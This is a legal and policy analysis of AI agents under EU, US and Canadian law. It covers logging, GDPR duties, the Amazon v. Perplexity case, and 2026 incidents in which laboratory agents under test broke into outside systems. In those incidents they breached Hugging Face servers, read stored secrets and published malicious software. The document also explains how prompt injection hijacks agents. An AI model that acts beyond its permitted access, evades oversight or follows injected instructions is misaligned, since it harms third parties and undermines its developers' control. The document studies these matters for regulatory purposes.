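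Identification also makes an agent easier to exclude. Staufer and colleagues recount that Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching pages for a user works just like a human assistant. Amazon has an understandable interest in knowing what is using its site, but it could also turn away agents that steer customers to other shops. Until developers can expect fair treatment for agents that identify themselves, they have a reason to make their agents look like ordinary Chrome browsers.

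For a small integrator, signing requests and publishing a key should cost little. But large websites, or the security companies that filter their traffic, may accept only keys on an approved list and make it slow or expensive to join. A rule could prevent much of this by requiring sites to recognise any valid signature and to block agents based on their conduct. Sites would then have to accept some extra abuse from newcomers with no record, which seems reasonable for a toner order but perhaps less so for a bank transfer.

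### Logging duties in the AI Act

Once an agent has its own identity, logs can record its actions under that identity. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

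In the Belgian case, these duties will bind the integrator and the firm from December 2027. They will not bind the supplier or the search service, and the AI Act's model rules do not require the laboratory to log each customer's requests. If the integrator sold purchasing as a separate product, the Act would not require anyone to log its payments. Even for high-risk systems, the Act prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, so an integrator could plausibly decide that a toner payment is not a relevant event.

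Six months is also short for commercial disputes. If the firm and the supplier have a dispute in the ninth month of their twelve-month contract, the firm will still have the invoice but may lawfully have deleted the record of how the agent came to accept the terms. Serious incident reports, which fall under separate rules, depend on the same logs.

Existing products vary widely in what they show their users. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions. Another 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

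### Tracing a wrong payment

Suppose the office agent pays €1,900 for a box of pens priced at €19. A useful log would contain linked entries like these. Each entry would also give the task number, the agent's identifier, the manager who delegated the authority, and the software and model versions.

| Entry | Time | Tool call | Result | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Mailbox: open supplier's message | Invoice saved as file 7C1E | Manager's standing instruction |
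| 2 | 09:14:05 | PDF reader: find total in file 7C1E | €1,900 | Entry 1 |
| 3 | 09:14:09 | Order database: look up order 3307 | €19 | Entry 1 |
| 4 | 09:14:15 | Approval request: pay €1,900 | Manager approved after 6 seconds | Entry 2 |
| 5 | 09:14:22 | Card: pay €1,900 | Paid, reference P-88 | Entries 2 and 4 |

An investigator would start with the payment and follow the last column back to the PDF reader. The saved invoice shows €19.00, so the PDF reader lost the decimal point. The agent had already found the correct price in the order database but did not compare the two figures before asking for approval. The manager then took six seconds to approve a payment of a hundred times the correct amount. If the record had contained only the last two entries, the firm would probably have blamed her alone.

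In comments to NIST (available on the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's website), the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition called for records that clearly distinguish human intent from what the agent did. Here the fourth entry does this by showing the exact amount the manager approved.

The last column is the hardest to produce. A language model processes all the earlier results together, and its output does not show which of them produced the €1,900. The software around the model can help by labelling each value with its source and making the payment tool reject amounts that have no label. Booth and colleagues list this kind of tracking as a possible area of work for the project.

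A common way to protect a log against tampering is to include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later changes entry 4, it will no longer match the fingerprint in entry 5. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the firm should regularly deposit the latest one with an outsider. Fingerprints can also reduce the privacy risk, because the log can store a fingerprint of each email instead of its full text. But if the firm deletes an original invoice, nobody can check whether an error came from the PDF reader or the supplier.

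### What developers publish about safety

A firm choosing an agent would also want to know how the developer tested it. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of information on safety, evaluation and social impact for each of their 30 agents, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields. Enterprise agents, which a firm like the Belgian one would most likely buy, had the highest share of missing fields, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products.

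Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card (a published report on capabilities and safety) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one.

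The researchers relied on public documents and corrections from developers, and did not test the products. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The figures therefore measure what companies publish, and a company may test thoroughly without publishing anything. The researchers also collected the data before Article 50 began to apply, so the finding that 21 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI may already be out of date in Europe. Article 50 is less likely to have closed the gaps in safety information, because it does not require anyone to publish test results.

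Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. Some enterprise vendors may share test results privately with large customers, which the Index would not capture, but a firm with 40 employees is unlikely to be one of those customers.

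## Data protection and security when an agent can read and act

The inbox, browser and memory an agent works with contain personal data, as do the logs that let a firm trace a wrong payment. A chatbot mostly handles what its user types and answers that same user, but an office agent reads messages from strangers, keeps notes on them and writes to other strangers, so it can pass information to someone who should not have it.

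Suppose one of the sixty applicants works for the toner supplier, and her application is in the same inbox as the supplier's price list. While negotiating, the agent might mention that a member of the supplier's sales team has applied to join the firm. Her employer would then know that she wants to leave, even though nobody had broken into any system and the firm was entitled to have both documents.

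Gardhouse and colleagues describe such cases as violations of contextual integrity, the principle that information should stay within the setting for which people shared it. They cite a 2025 case in which a start-up's agent told an outsider about a possible company acquisition, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. The agent had looked up the information and passed it on, rather than repeating something from its training data. Using separate agents for calendars, finances and browsing is only a partial remedy, because a company that runs all of them on the same infrastructure can still combine their data or lose all of it in one breach.

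### Instructions in the text an agent reads

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can get an agent to read their text, for instance on a web page or in a job application, can therefore try to redirect it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker needs no password, because the firm has already given the agent access.

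Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that such an attack can work without the user clicking on anything. It may also take effect much later if the agent saves the text in its memory. An injection usually makes a chatbot give a bad answer, but it could make the office agent send out sixty CVs.

Filters help, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attacker sends 100 different emails, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. Privacy International, a campaign group, concludes in *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* that the industry has no real answer to prompt injection. That seems fair about detection, but a firm can also limit what a deceived agent can do.

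### The rule of two

The AEPD recommends a minimum safeguard of this kind, the "rule of 2", which began as a security rule for web browsers in 2021. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities:

- processing input that nobody has verified, such as incoming email,
- accessing sensitive information, and
- taking actions automatically, such as sending a message or changing a record.

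The authority's example of a forbidden configuration is an agent that answers email automatically and has unrestricted access to the user's files. The office agent has all three abilities and also a payment card.

The firm could comply by dividing the work among separate agents. A recruitment agent could read and rank applications but leave every message and decision to the manager. A purchasing agent could read suppliers' messages and place orders without access to the inbox or the applicants' files. An agent that acknowledges applications could use names and addresses from a checked database, as long as it never read the applications.

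This division helps but leaves two weaknesses. A supplier's message could still trick the purchasing agent into ordering 500 cartridges, so the firm also needs a spending cap. If the recruitment agent passes a summary to the agent that sends acknowledgements, the summary can carry an injected instruction. The AEPD treats the rule as a starting point focused on cybersecurity, and an agent that follows it may still use inaccurate data or more data than it needs.

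Nannini and colleagues argue for restricting an agent's privileges outside the language model. For example, a payment tool can reject any order above €200, whatever the model produces. If the limit is only written into the text the model reads, an attacker can try to override it.

### The firm's duties under the GDPR

European data protection authorities have published little about agents so far. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, included agentic AI among six trends in its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025). The EDPS's head, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, describes people as "AI shepherds" guiding an autonomous flock. The report looks ahead at technology and gives no firm instructions. According to the EDPS website, a newer edition covers AI integration protocols and AI-based monitoring of employees, which both matter for an agent with access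 to a whole company's mail.

The Spanish guidance is much more practical. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* finds no guidance of comparable depth from any other European authority. The Spanish guidance does not bind the Belgian authority, but both countries' authorities apply the GDPR.

Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which for the office agent is the Belgian firm. An integrator that runs the agent for the firm is a processor and must follow the firm's instructions. The laboratory whose model receives the emails is normally a processor too. If the laboratory used the applicants' CVs to train its next model for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use and need its own legal basis. The firm has to map these data flows, sign contracts with its processors and make sure transfers to the United States have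 a valid legal basis. The AI Act places its heaviest duties for the same product on the integrator, so a small firm that has read only the AI Act could easily underestimate its own duties under the GDPR.

Purpose limitation means the firm must collect data for specific, explicit purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. "Office assistance" is too vague to count as such a purpose. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, uses the term "purpose creep" for the risk that organisations will define their purposes too broadly because an agent's tasks are open-ended, according to Wired-Gov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI*. The firm should treat recruitment, purchasing and correspondence as separate purposes. The job application from the supplier's employee then belongs to recruitment only, and the agent should not have access to it when negotiating over toner. The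 AEPD suggests dividing an agent's memory by purpose, then by case and by user.

Data minimisation requires the firm to use no more personal data than is necessary for each purpose. The AEPD suggests asking an event's organiser whether a particular employee is on the guest list instead of downloading the list. Similarly, to buy toner, the office agent needs the toner order and the supplier's replies, and has no reason to search ten years of correspondence. More context often improves an agent's work, so a firm that takes minimisation seriously may have to accept somewhat worse results. An agent can also reduce exposure, for example by removing applicants' names before a manager reads their applications.

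The GDPR requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The AEPD does not think every use of an agent needs one, but using an agent to rank job applicants very probably does. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt how much such assessments achieve for agents. Assessments work best when the firm knows in advance which data it will process and why, while an agent may select its sources during the task. The GDPR requires a review when the risk changes, but this depends on someone noticing the change.

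### An applicant asks for her data

Suppose the applicant whom the agent ranked eleventh asks the firm for a copy of her personal data. The firm normally has one month to reply, and up to two more if the request is complex. Without an agent, it would search the mailbox and the personnel files, but because it used one, it has to search other places too.

| Where the data is | What it may contain | Complication |
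|---|---|---|
| Firm's mailbox | Her application and messages about her | The messages also name other people |
| Agent's memory | Notes and inferences, such as a career gap | A note may describe her without naming her |
| Agent's logs | Searches, her rank, the rejection email | The integrator may hold them |
| Laboratory's servers | Text sent to the model, including her CV | The contract determines how long copies remain |

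The applicant's rank and any inference about her are personal data, even if the inference is wrong. The firm must give her both but should leave out the other applicants' names. It must also tell her why it is processing the data, which recipients or types of recipient receive it, and how long it will be kept. If the ranking amounted to a solely automated decision, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

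The integrator and the laboratory, as processors, have to help the firm answer. Their ability to do so depends on how they built the product. If the agent files notes by case, the firm can retrieve hers with the application number, but if it stores everything in one pool, somebody has to search the pool for passages about her. The AEPD therefore wants memory and logs designed from the start so that people can access, correct and erase their data. The manager has the same rights, since the logs record what she asked the agent to do and could otherwise be used to monitor her closely.

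Correcting an agent's notes is harder than deleting a single file. If the agent has wrongly noted that the applicant left her last job after a dispute, the firm must correct the note and make sure the agent doesn't recreate the error from an old email. Deleting her file also won't remove a lesson that no longer identifies anyone, such as the agent's preference against career gaps. The GDPR gives her few ways to challenge that preference, though discrimination law might give her more.

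### ePrivacy and the Cyber Resilience Act

The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications and of people's devices. Software generally needs the user's consent to store or read information on a device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. A browser agent that takes screenshots arguably reads information from the device. If so, it would not need consent to capture the shop page where it is placing an order, because that is necessary for the service, but it would probably need consent to capture a medical appointment open in another window.

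Agents also encounter consent requests on other companies' websites. If the office agent clicks "accept all" on a cookie banner because that is the quickest way to order toner, probably nobody has made an informed choice. The AEPD says controllers should not let agents give consent automatically without some control. A default of refusing optional cookies would be easy to build. The ePrivacy Directive also restricts unsolicited marketing email, which is why Nannini and colleagues list it among the laws that sales agents trigger.

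The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including software. It would cover an agent that the integrator sells as an installed program, and the remote services the program depends on. An agent that customers use only through a website may not be covered. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

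One of those duties, to place products on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, is hard to reconcile with prompt injection, because susceptibility to injected instructions is both well known and exploitable. A strict reading could keep nearly every agent that reads email off the European market. A more plausible reading is that, because the Act ties its requirements to the manufacturer's risk assessment, narrow permissions and spending caps could make the remaining weakness acceptable. Manufacturers will need to know which reading applies before December 2027.

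The GDPR already covers successful attacks. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the office agent email all sixty applications to a stranger. The firm must notify the Belgian data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless it is unlikely to put the applicants at risk, and must also tell the applicants if the risk is high. The regulation also requires security appropriate to the risk. A firm that had given one unsupervised agent all three abilities in the AEPD's rule would struggle to show it had met this standard.

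### Misuse under the AI Act and the Code of Practice

Gardhouse and colleagues distinguish criminals who run their own agents from those who hijack somebody else's. They cite Anthropic's report that a group, most likely backed by the Chinese state, used its own agents, based on Claude, for cyber-espionage. In a case of hijacking, Google's coding agent Antigravity read instructions hidden in a website, then collected and sent out login details and code. Agents also lower the skill an attacker needs.

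The AI Act's rules for AI systems do little to address misuse. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or outputs. Its examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection fits the second example reasonably well, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the list concentrates on tampering at particular points. It barely covers an attacker who leads an agent through many steps that each look harmless. Deployers' duty to follow the provider's instructions adds little protection.

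The Code of Practice goes further for models with systemic risk. Providers that follow it must consider how people could use a model for cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, or large-scale manipulation, and must leave a safety margin for unlikely but severe harm. They can release a model in stages and widen access as evidence of safe use accumulates. They must also protect the model from theft, including by their own staff, and prevent it from copying itself out of their control.

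Gardhouse and colleagues therefore find that the Act's binding rules for systems are weaker on misuse than the voluntary Code for models. The Code also has limits. Filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, and staged release gives the provider no influence over the tools a customer adds after getting access. The laboratory can make its model harder to deceive, but it cannot decide whether the Belgian firm's agent should see both CVs and supplier emails.

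The Code helps much less with privacy because it does not treat privacy harm as a systemic risk by default. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the remaining duties are poorly matched to what each company can see. Providers of the most capable models must manage systemic risks continuously but rarely see how a particular customer's agent uses personal data. Integrators and deployers are closer to that use, but the AI Act frames their data duties mostly as checks before the system goes into service. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board that deployers may also have to assess whether the laboratory trained its model lawfully. Deployers depend on information from the laboratory to make that assessment.

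### Privacy and agent security in North America

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Separate laws cover fields such as health and credit, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including false promises about security. Some states have broader laws. Since January 2026, California's law, which applies to larger businesses and covers job applicants, has required risk assessments for processing that presents significant privacy risks. Businesses must submit these assessments to the state's privacy agency by April 2028, and an executive must attest to them under penalty of perjury, according to VentureBeat's *DataGrail report finds your vendor may be sending data to AI models*.

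If the Belgian firm were in Chicago, the applicant would probably have no general right to see the agent's notes about her. Her position would be little better at an ordinary office in Toronto. Canada's federal private-sector privacy act, PIPEDA, gives people access to their data, but it covers job applicants only at federally regulated employers such as banks and airlines.

Federal work on agent security in the United States consists of requests for information and voluntary standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) requested information on the subject by 9 March 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published in February, made the responses part of a wider programme to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. CAISI also planned listening sessions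 from April on barriers to adoption in particular sectors. The programme aims both to make agents secure and to get more companies to use them, and it imposes no duties.

In 2026, Canada joined other governments in issuing guidance on adopting agents. This guidance is also only advisory, but it could matter after an incident, because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider what public authorities had recommended.

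### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent often needs to enter systems that belong to someone else. The court case *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether the user's permission is enough to allow this. It involves Perplexity's Comet browser, whose Assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

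Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity still declined to identify the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and its Californian counterpart. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

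On 9 March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial. Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals court ruling against a company that kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. On this view, users' consent could not replace Amazon's. Chesney also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, but the appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

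The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers at all, because the user accessed them with the Assistant's help. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this was the first federal appeals court ruling on agents and the CFAA. The court did not finally decide Amazon's claims. It sent the case back to the district court for further proceedings (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026), and the trial record could still change the result.

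The ruling helps agent developers, but it does not establish that a user's consent overrides a site's objection. The court decided the prior question of who entered the site, not whether that person had permission. Its answer also depends on how Comet works. A shopper who asks the Assistant to find an item is using it much like any other browser feature. An agent that logs in from the integrator's servers under a standing instruction, without the user present, looks less like the user's tool and more like the service in *Power Ventures*.

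Perplexity's comparison of its agent to a human assistant is a reasonable argument for giving the user's consent great weight, especially under a statute that carries criminal penalties. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the statutes (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*). However, the user cannot consent on behalf of the site, which bears burdens such as extra traffic or an account taken over by an injected instruction, or on behalf of other people whose data appears on the page.

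Contract law may become the main way to settle these conflicts. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* predicts that companies will rely more on their terms of service. If an online toner shop's terms prohibit agents, a firm cannot change its agreement with the shop by authorizing its own agent to order there. The shop could close the firm's account, and the firm would then have to order toner by hand or find a shop that accepts agents.

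## Agents that escape control during testing or internal use

In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were testing entered outside organisations' systems without anyone's permission. At least two of the models involved were for internal research only. These cases differ from that of Perplexity's browser agent, which entered Amazon's store because a customer had asked it to.

European AI law is poorly suited to agents that escape control during testing or internal use, because most of it applies only once a company puts a product on the market. That timing works for a product like a toaster, which will probably damage only the manufacturer's workshop if it catches fire there. But an agent with network access can damage a stranger's property while its developer is still testing it. It can do the same when the developer uses it internally, for example to write software, before or without releasing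 it.

### What the laboratories disclosed

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that evaluating its models had led to a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's longer account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to an internal research model whose agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, inside OpenAI.

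This news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious one, the model extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, 15 real systems ran malicious software that the model had published. Two of the organisations did not notice the access until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

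In a case similar to Anthropic's, Google's Gemini accessed the protected systems of three companies during a test run by the same outside evaluator, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said the model caused no damage and stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. Meta has also reported an incident, according to Axios.

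| Developer | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | 19–20 July | 21 July; full report on 26 August |
| Anthropic | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google | May 2026 | Not public | 18 September |

The companies explain these events differently. OpenAI calls its models' actions misaligned, meaning they departed from the goals its staff had set. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure, and Google denies that its case involved misalignment. The distinction matters little to the owner of a damaged server, but it matters to engineers and could matter in law, because several of the rules below depend on whether a developer "lost control" of its model.

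### The exclusions for research and testing

Article 2 of the AI Act contains two exclusions that a laboratory could invoke. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. The definition of a GPAI model also excludes models that a developer uses for research or prototyping before release.

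Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act does not apply to development and testing. He said it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent has been put into service. The Act's definitions support him. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face in July, and a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU as part of a commercial activity. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, or uses it itself in the EU, for its intended purpose.

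Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission might argue that a test falls into this category once the agent reaches a real server. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check compliance. An agent reaching a real server by accident does not fit that definition well.

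The exclusion is weaker for models that customers can already buy, because it covers only activity before release. Two of Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, so the legal position may depend on whether the company had released each model in the EU by the test date.

The rules are even less clear about internal use. According to a recital, the duties for GPAI models should not apply to a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if nobody's rights are affected. This suggests that the duties can sometimes apply to internal use. A laboratory that relies on an unreleased agent to write the code of its commercial products might struggle to argue that this use is not essential.

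### When systemic-risk duties begin

The Commission takes a much broader view. It told the news site Tech Policy Press that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data.

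The main test for systemic risk is the amount of computation used to train a model. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a GPAI model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 operations. This exceeds the European threshold but is less than a fifth of the 10^26 that American frontier laws use.

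The text of the AI Act gives the Commission two good arguments that providers' duties begin before a model is released. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release or use. The word "development" would add little if the duty began only at release. Article 52 also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. A company can know this before training has finished, so at least this duty applies to unreleased models.

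These provisions can be reconciled with Article 2 for a model being developed for the market, since the developer will become its provider and has to manage the risks of developing it. They are much harder to apply to a model that the company never plans to sell, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The Commission could still argue that OpenAI is the provider of other models with systemic risk, and that poor containment shows a failure to manage the risks of developing those models. This argument would require evidence about the released models, which a breach by an unrelated research model might not provide.

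A Commission official who spoke to Euronews anonymously took a narrower position, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. This is a sensible policy on which cases to pursue, but it is hard to find a basis for it in the Act. If the Act's duties apply from pre-training, the Commission can enforce them without an escape. If they begin only when a model is sold, an escape does not trigger them. The virus comparison also partly undermines the Commission's position, because biosafety rules bind a laboratory whether or not it sells anything. That is a good reason to write such rules for AI laboratories, but it does not show that the AI Act already contains them.

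### Loss of control and incident reports under the Code

The Code of Practice is more specific about what a developer should do before release. Signatories must always consider loss of control, as well as misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The Commission's summary of the duties adds threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta, according to Tech Policy Press.

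The Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories should check for capabilities that could lead to it, such as acting autonomously, planning over long periods and evading oversight, and for tendencies such as deception. They should also repeat lighter evaluations at set points during development, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation or the model gains access to new tools. These checks would cover much of what went wrong in 2026. However, signatories don't have to give the AI Office a full report on a model's risks until they are about to place it on the market, so a model that stays inside the company may never have one.

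Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to

- a death or serious harm to someone's health,
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

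The Code sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to make a first report if their model may have been involved in disrupting critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

Each deadline starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company looked for such cases only in late July, after OpenAI's announcement, so no deadline would have started before then. At OpenAI, one team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in July. Shortening a deadline from five days to three would not have helped in either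 case, but requiring developers to monitor test runs and pass on warnings internally probably would have.

The Commission already regards some testing incidents as reportable. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about its models leaving their test environment in May and interacting with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If Scannell is right about Article 2, the Act did not require OpenAI to submit that report.

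### From information requests to planned investigations

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Two days later it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that Brussels had learned of the Hugging Face breach "from a corporate blog" (The Next Web).

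The AI Office then sent providers of the most advanced models formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies over the hacks. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient.

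On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

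The companies could also argue that the Commission may not fine them for the incidents OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed, because all of them happened before it had the power to fine anyone. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that poor containment had continued into August. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web pointed out that it can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers to an information request. That may be easier to prove than a breach of duties whose scope lawyers dispute.

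### Internal use in the state frontier laws

The American frontier laws mostly avoid the European dispute because they can apply to a developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model, before it has sold anything.

California's SB-53 directly addresses internal use. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

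The law's incident reports are much narrower. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its numerical parameters), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury,
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised,
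- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the Hugging Face breach injured anyone, so it would not have counted as loss of control in California. The fourth category might have covered it, but somebody would have had to show deception and a higher catastrophic risk. That category excludes behaviour that arises in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

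As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, closely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, but New York's maximum rises to $3 million for later violations, while California's stays at $1 million. Illinois's SB-315 is similar to these laws.

New York's shorter deadline helps when an incident is still going on, because other companies can check whether the same agent has reached their systems. But it applies to the same rare events. For most of the incidents of 2026, a developer would first have had to decide whether the law covered them, and California's wording usually would not have covered them.

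### What the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act would replace these rules with federal ones. Lori Trahan's office says the bill's preemption clause targets all three state laws. The bill's July text sets out three tiers, each of which includes the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending are both counted over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties added |
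|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report on each new model they deploy |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo yearly audits; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
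| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by government |

A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model, and giving a model to an outside company mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A model under test would therefore need no public report. Its developer would still have to report incidents, and a large developer would have to explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally.

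The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon when that help is not publicly available; evade the control of its developer or user; or act "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

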